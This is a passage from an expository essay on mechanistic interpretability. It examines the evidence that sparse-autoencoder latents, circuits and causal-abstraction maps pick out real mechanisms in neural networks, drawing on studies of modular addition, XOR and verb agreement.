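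Atticus Geiger and colleagues found that a trained network followed this algorithm, but they could match the two only after rotating the axes of the network's activation space. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation to make the predictions correct. The variable B₂ therefore corresponded to a direction or a small subspace rather than a set of neurons.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses this example to set out three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent it. B₂ meets the last condition because researchers can set it to "different" when the pair matches, which makes the network give the wrong answer. Few latents have passed a comparable set of tests.

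### An audit of SAE features

*Case Study*, an audit on the website Mechanistic Validity, compares the evidence for both typical and famous latents with standards from philosophy, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. Latents clearly pass only one of its 27 criteria, which requires researchers to state the level of description they are working at. The audit rates six criteria as untested.

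The audit's best evidence comes from a minority of strong latents. Ablating these sometimes harms the network's performance on the relevant inputs, and amplifying them can change its output. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The audit's analogy is an unnaturally large dose of a drug. A strong response shows that the direction can affect the output, but the latent may have little influence at ordinary strength. At still higher strengths, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent.

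Selectivity is one of the main gaps in the evidence. If researchers suppress a latent labelled "deception", they should check whether the model also becomes worse at sarcasm, fiction or arithmetic. Otherwise they can't rule out that the latent might represent formal language or long sentences instead. The evidence for the label is also often circular, because it comes from the same passages that suggested it.

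Some of the audit's criticisms are out of date. It says that nobody has systematically measured how well latents recur across seeds, but Gerasimov and colleagues have since compared 96 SAEs. It also treats the links between latents as unmapped, although Anthropic's researchers have traced how some latents affect later ones. The criticism about selectivity is harder to dismiss. Jin and colleagues used benchmarks that check for unintended effects, but these cover a few properties, not a whole dictionary.

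The audit's most general charge, that "the instrument creates the object", applies to any learned tool. The audit draws too sharp a contrast between probes and circuits, which it says measure something already in the network, and SAEs, which it says construct the list of latents that researchers study. Researchers also train probes and rotations, so those tools can produce artefacts too. The remedy is to use an intervention whose outcome the tool's training did not already reward. An SAE's training does not reward any particular effect on the network's output, so an ablation is a fair test of a latent. Distributed alignment search does reward such effects, so its success on the inputs used in training proves much less.

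### Causal tests of whole groups

Groups need their own tests, because a latent that passes every individual test may still be unrelated to the others under the same heading. Barez and colleagues make the related point that studying features describes activations in isolation, whereas studying circuits shows how components work together.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a good example of features that work in a similar way as well as respond to similar shapes. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues found that the weights leading into one curve detector were roughly a rotated copy of the weights leading into another. They then wrote weights for a set of curve detectors by hand, following this pattern, and replaced the originals with them. The replacements restored part of the accuracy that the network lost without any curve detectors. This is direct evidence about the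 whole family, because the researchers built every replacement from the same rule.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a simple copying task to test groups of connections in language models. In the task, a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, is later given A B C again, and must predict D. The researchers ran the task separately with words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixed sample. For each condition, a search program removed connections that seemed unimportant, leaving a circuit. Across five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

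The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but connections found only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with words from other bands. The differences alone therefore would not justify a splitter in counting two mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also did not disrupt the copying. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the method distinguished them.

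This is strong evidence against splitting this mechanism by word frequency. The search program gave different circuits even when rerun on the same frequency band, so some of the variation came from the search. The study did not look at features within each component, where a difference might still exist. The result also depended on a strict scoring method. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In this study, doing so raised the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid the pattern.

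Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, take up Craver's question by asking when two networks have the same mechanism. Their method tests this without requiring a description of the mechanism. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its original network than to those of the other. If similarity does not show which network a variant came from, the two networks score close to 1.

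Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built the networks by hand to follow six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks that followed the same procedure scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The scores therefore support both a broad division into sorting and counting and a finer division into six. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that sameness depends on a chosen level of abstraction, as Craver would expect. The scores still limit that choice, because they don't support a group containing one sorting procedure and one counting procedure.

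A causal pattern can also be stable when latents are not, as in *PhysSAE*, where causal effects stayed about as localised when the researchers retrained the networks. This is only weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same, because two networks could have equally localised effects even if the parts involved serve different functions.

To test a group of latents, researchers would have to swap a whole block at once and compare the result with a prediction about the block. They would also have to say which block stands for which variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if two models agree under every matching intervention, their agreement may not show where in the network each variable is.

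### When almost any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction seems to offer what Craver thought was missing, an objective way to say that a network contains a certain mechanism. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it does not do so without further restrictions. If researchers may use any reversible map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, they can match almost any algorithm to any network. The proof makes five assumptions:

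1. The number of possible inputs is finite, or at least countable.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every layer can produce every possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Because every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's answer, and set activations that lead the network to that answer. The network then seems to follow the algorithm, even though the algorithm is in the map.

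Experiments by Sutter and colleagues showed the same problem. They used sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Anna". With a complex map, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to Pythia models whose weights were still random. They also matched it to small trained models that had never learned the task.

An unrestricted causal test therefore fails to separate real groups from invented ones, much as "grue" fits every emerald anyone has examined. One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. With linear maps, the match improved during training roughly as the model learned the task, as we would expect if the match reflected something real. But this response assumes that networks represent things linearly, and some small networks demonstrably do not.

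Another response is to require the match to hold for new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the complex maps on names that had not appeared in training, the match broke down. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* bases its reply on this point. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some map exists, but argues that not every such claim is explanatory. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A good map should support the same kind of prediction about a network. This reply is convincing, but it makes the causal test depend on the predictive one.

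Even simple maps can mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one direction that records the gender of a sentence's subject and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. English verbs do not change with gender, so there is no reason for the two directions to be connected in the model. A small calculation shows how a researcher could connect them by accident.

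Let the activations be (gender, number), with gender −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The verb is plural if number is above zero, and the later layers don't use gender. Both subjects are singular, so "man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "woman" gives (1, −0.5). Suppose the researcher's map picks out the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes. Copying the "woman" value along this direction into the "man" sentence adds (1, 1) to the activations, which gives (0, 0.5) and makes the verb plural. The map created this link between gender and verb number, but the result makes it look as though the model has a feature that gives feminine subjects plural verbs.

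Changing a direction in a language model can alter its answer even when removing that direction barely affects its accuracy. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had proposed that language models do this too. A 2026 study found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to hold the carried one, since replacing its value could change the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two-dimensional subspace that contained this direction reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. For a feature that the model clearly does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the direction that separated the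 two cases could line up with the one that changed the output.

These checks make it unlikely that the model relies on this subspace to carry, though the small drop in accuracy does not quite prove it, because the model might have compensated. They also suggest that researchers should treat a feature as real when the same direction both records a property and affects the output, and when removing that direction harms performance. Sutter and colleagues suspect that an SAE could make the same mistake by combining one direction that records a property and another that affects the output in a single latent.

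### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation meets the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logical steps compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

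The network was small enough to check every circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. A search in the other direction started with just two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000.

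Some of this variety may be harmless, since two circuits can differ in a connection that hardly matters. But many of the explanations involve different logical steps, and the standards provide no basis for choosing among them. A pragmatist can accept several explanations if each supports prediction and control, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the same motions. Those who want a single answer might require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

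The problem may shrink when networks learn more tasks. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations for each function, though training on more than four brought no noticeable further drop. Language models perform many tasks, so they may also have fewer alternative explanations. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had at least 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

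### A mechanism that researchers can write down

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add numbers modulo 113. It represents each number as an angle on several circles, each of which turns at a different rate. The later layers combine the angles for *a* and *b* with a standard identity,

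cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where *w* is the rate for one circle. The network gives the highest score to the answer that fits best on all the circles.

The features fall into groups, one for each rate, and both their causal role and their origin are fairly clear. Most neurons in the middle layer worked with a single rate. Removing the few rates that the network used ruined its answers, while removing everything else from the output did no harm. During training, the network first memorised the examples and gradually built the circles alongside them. A penalty on large weights then favoured the more compact solution and removed the memorised one.

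This is as good a case for a causally grounded group as interpretability has, but the groups do not recur exactly. A network trained from another seed has the same family but uses different rates, so a researcher who looked for one particular circle might not find it.

The explanation also needed revision, because later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks with the same circles do not add the angles in this way. These networks compute the sum from the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150, so the halfway point lies in the direction of 120 degrees. Doubling this gives 240, which is 8. The halfway point between 2 and 6 lies in the same direction, but closer to the centre. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre, so the network has to rely on its other circles.

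Zhong and colleagues called the two methods the Clock and the Pizza. Both give the same answers, but in a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, the strength of the signal depends on how far apart the two numbers are. A network's design affects which method it learns. Networks with ordinary attention, which can adjust the weight given to each number, tended to learn the Clock, while networks that had to weight both numbers equally tended to learn the Pizza. Anyone who had looked only at the circles would have put both kinds of network in one group.

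In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued for lumping the two methods together again, saying that both are versions of a more abstract procedure in which several groups of neurons each narrow down the answer. Their argument does not contradict the earlier findings. Even though researchers can write out the computation in these networks almost completely, they can still describe it as one mechanism or two.
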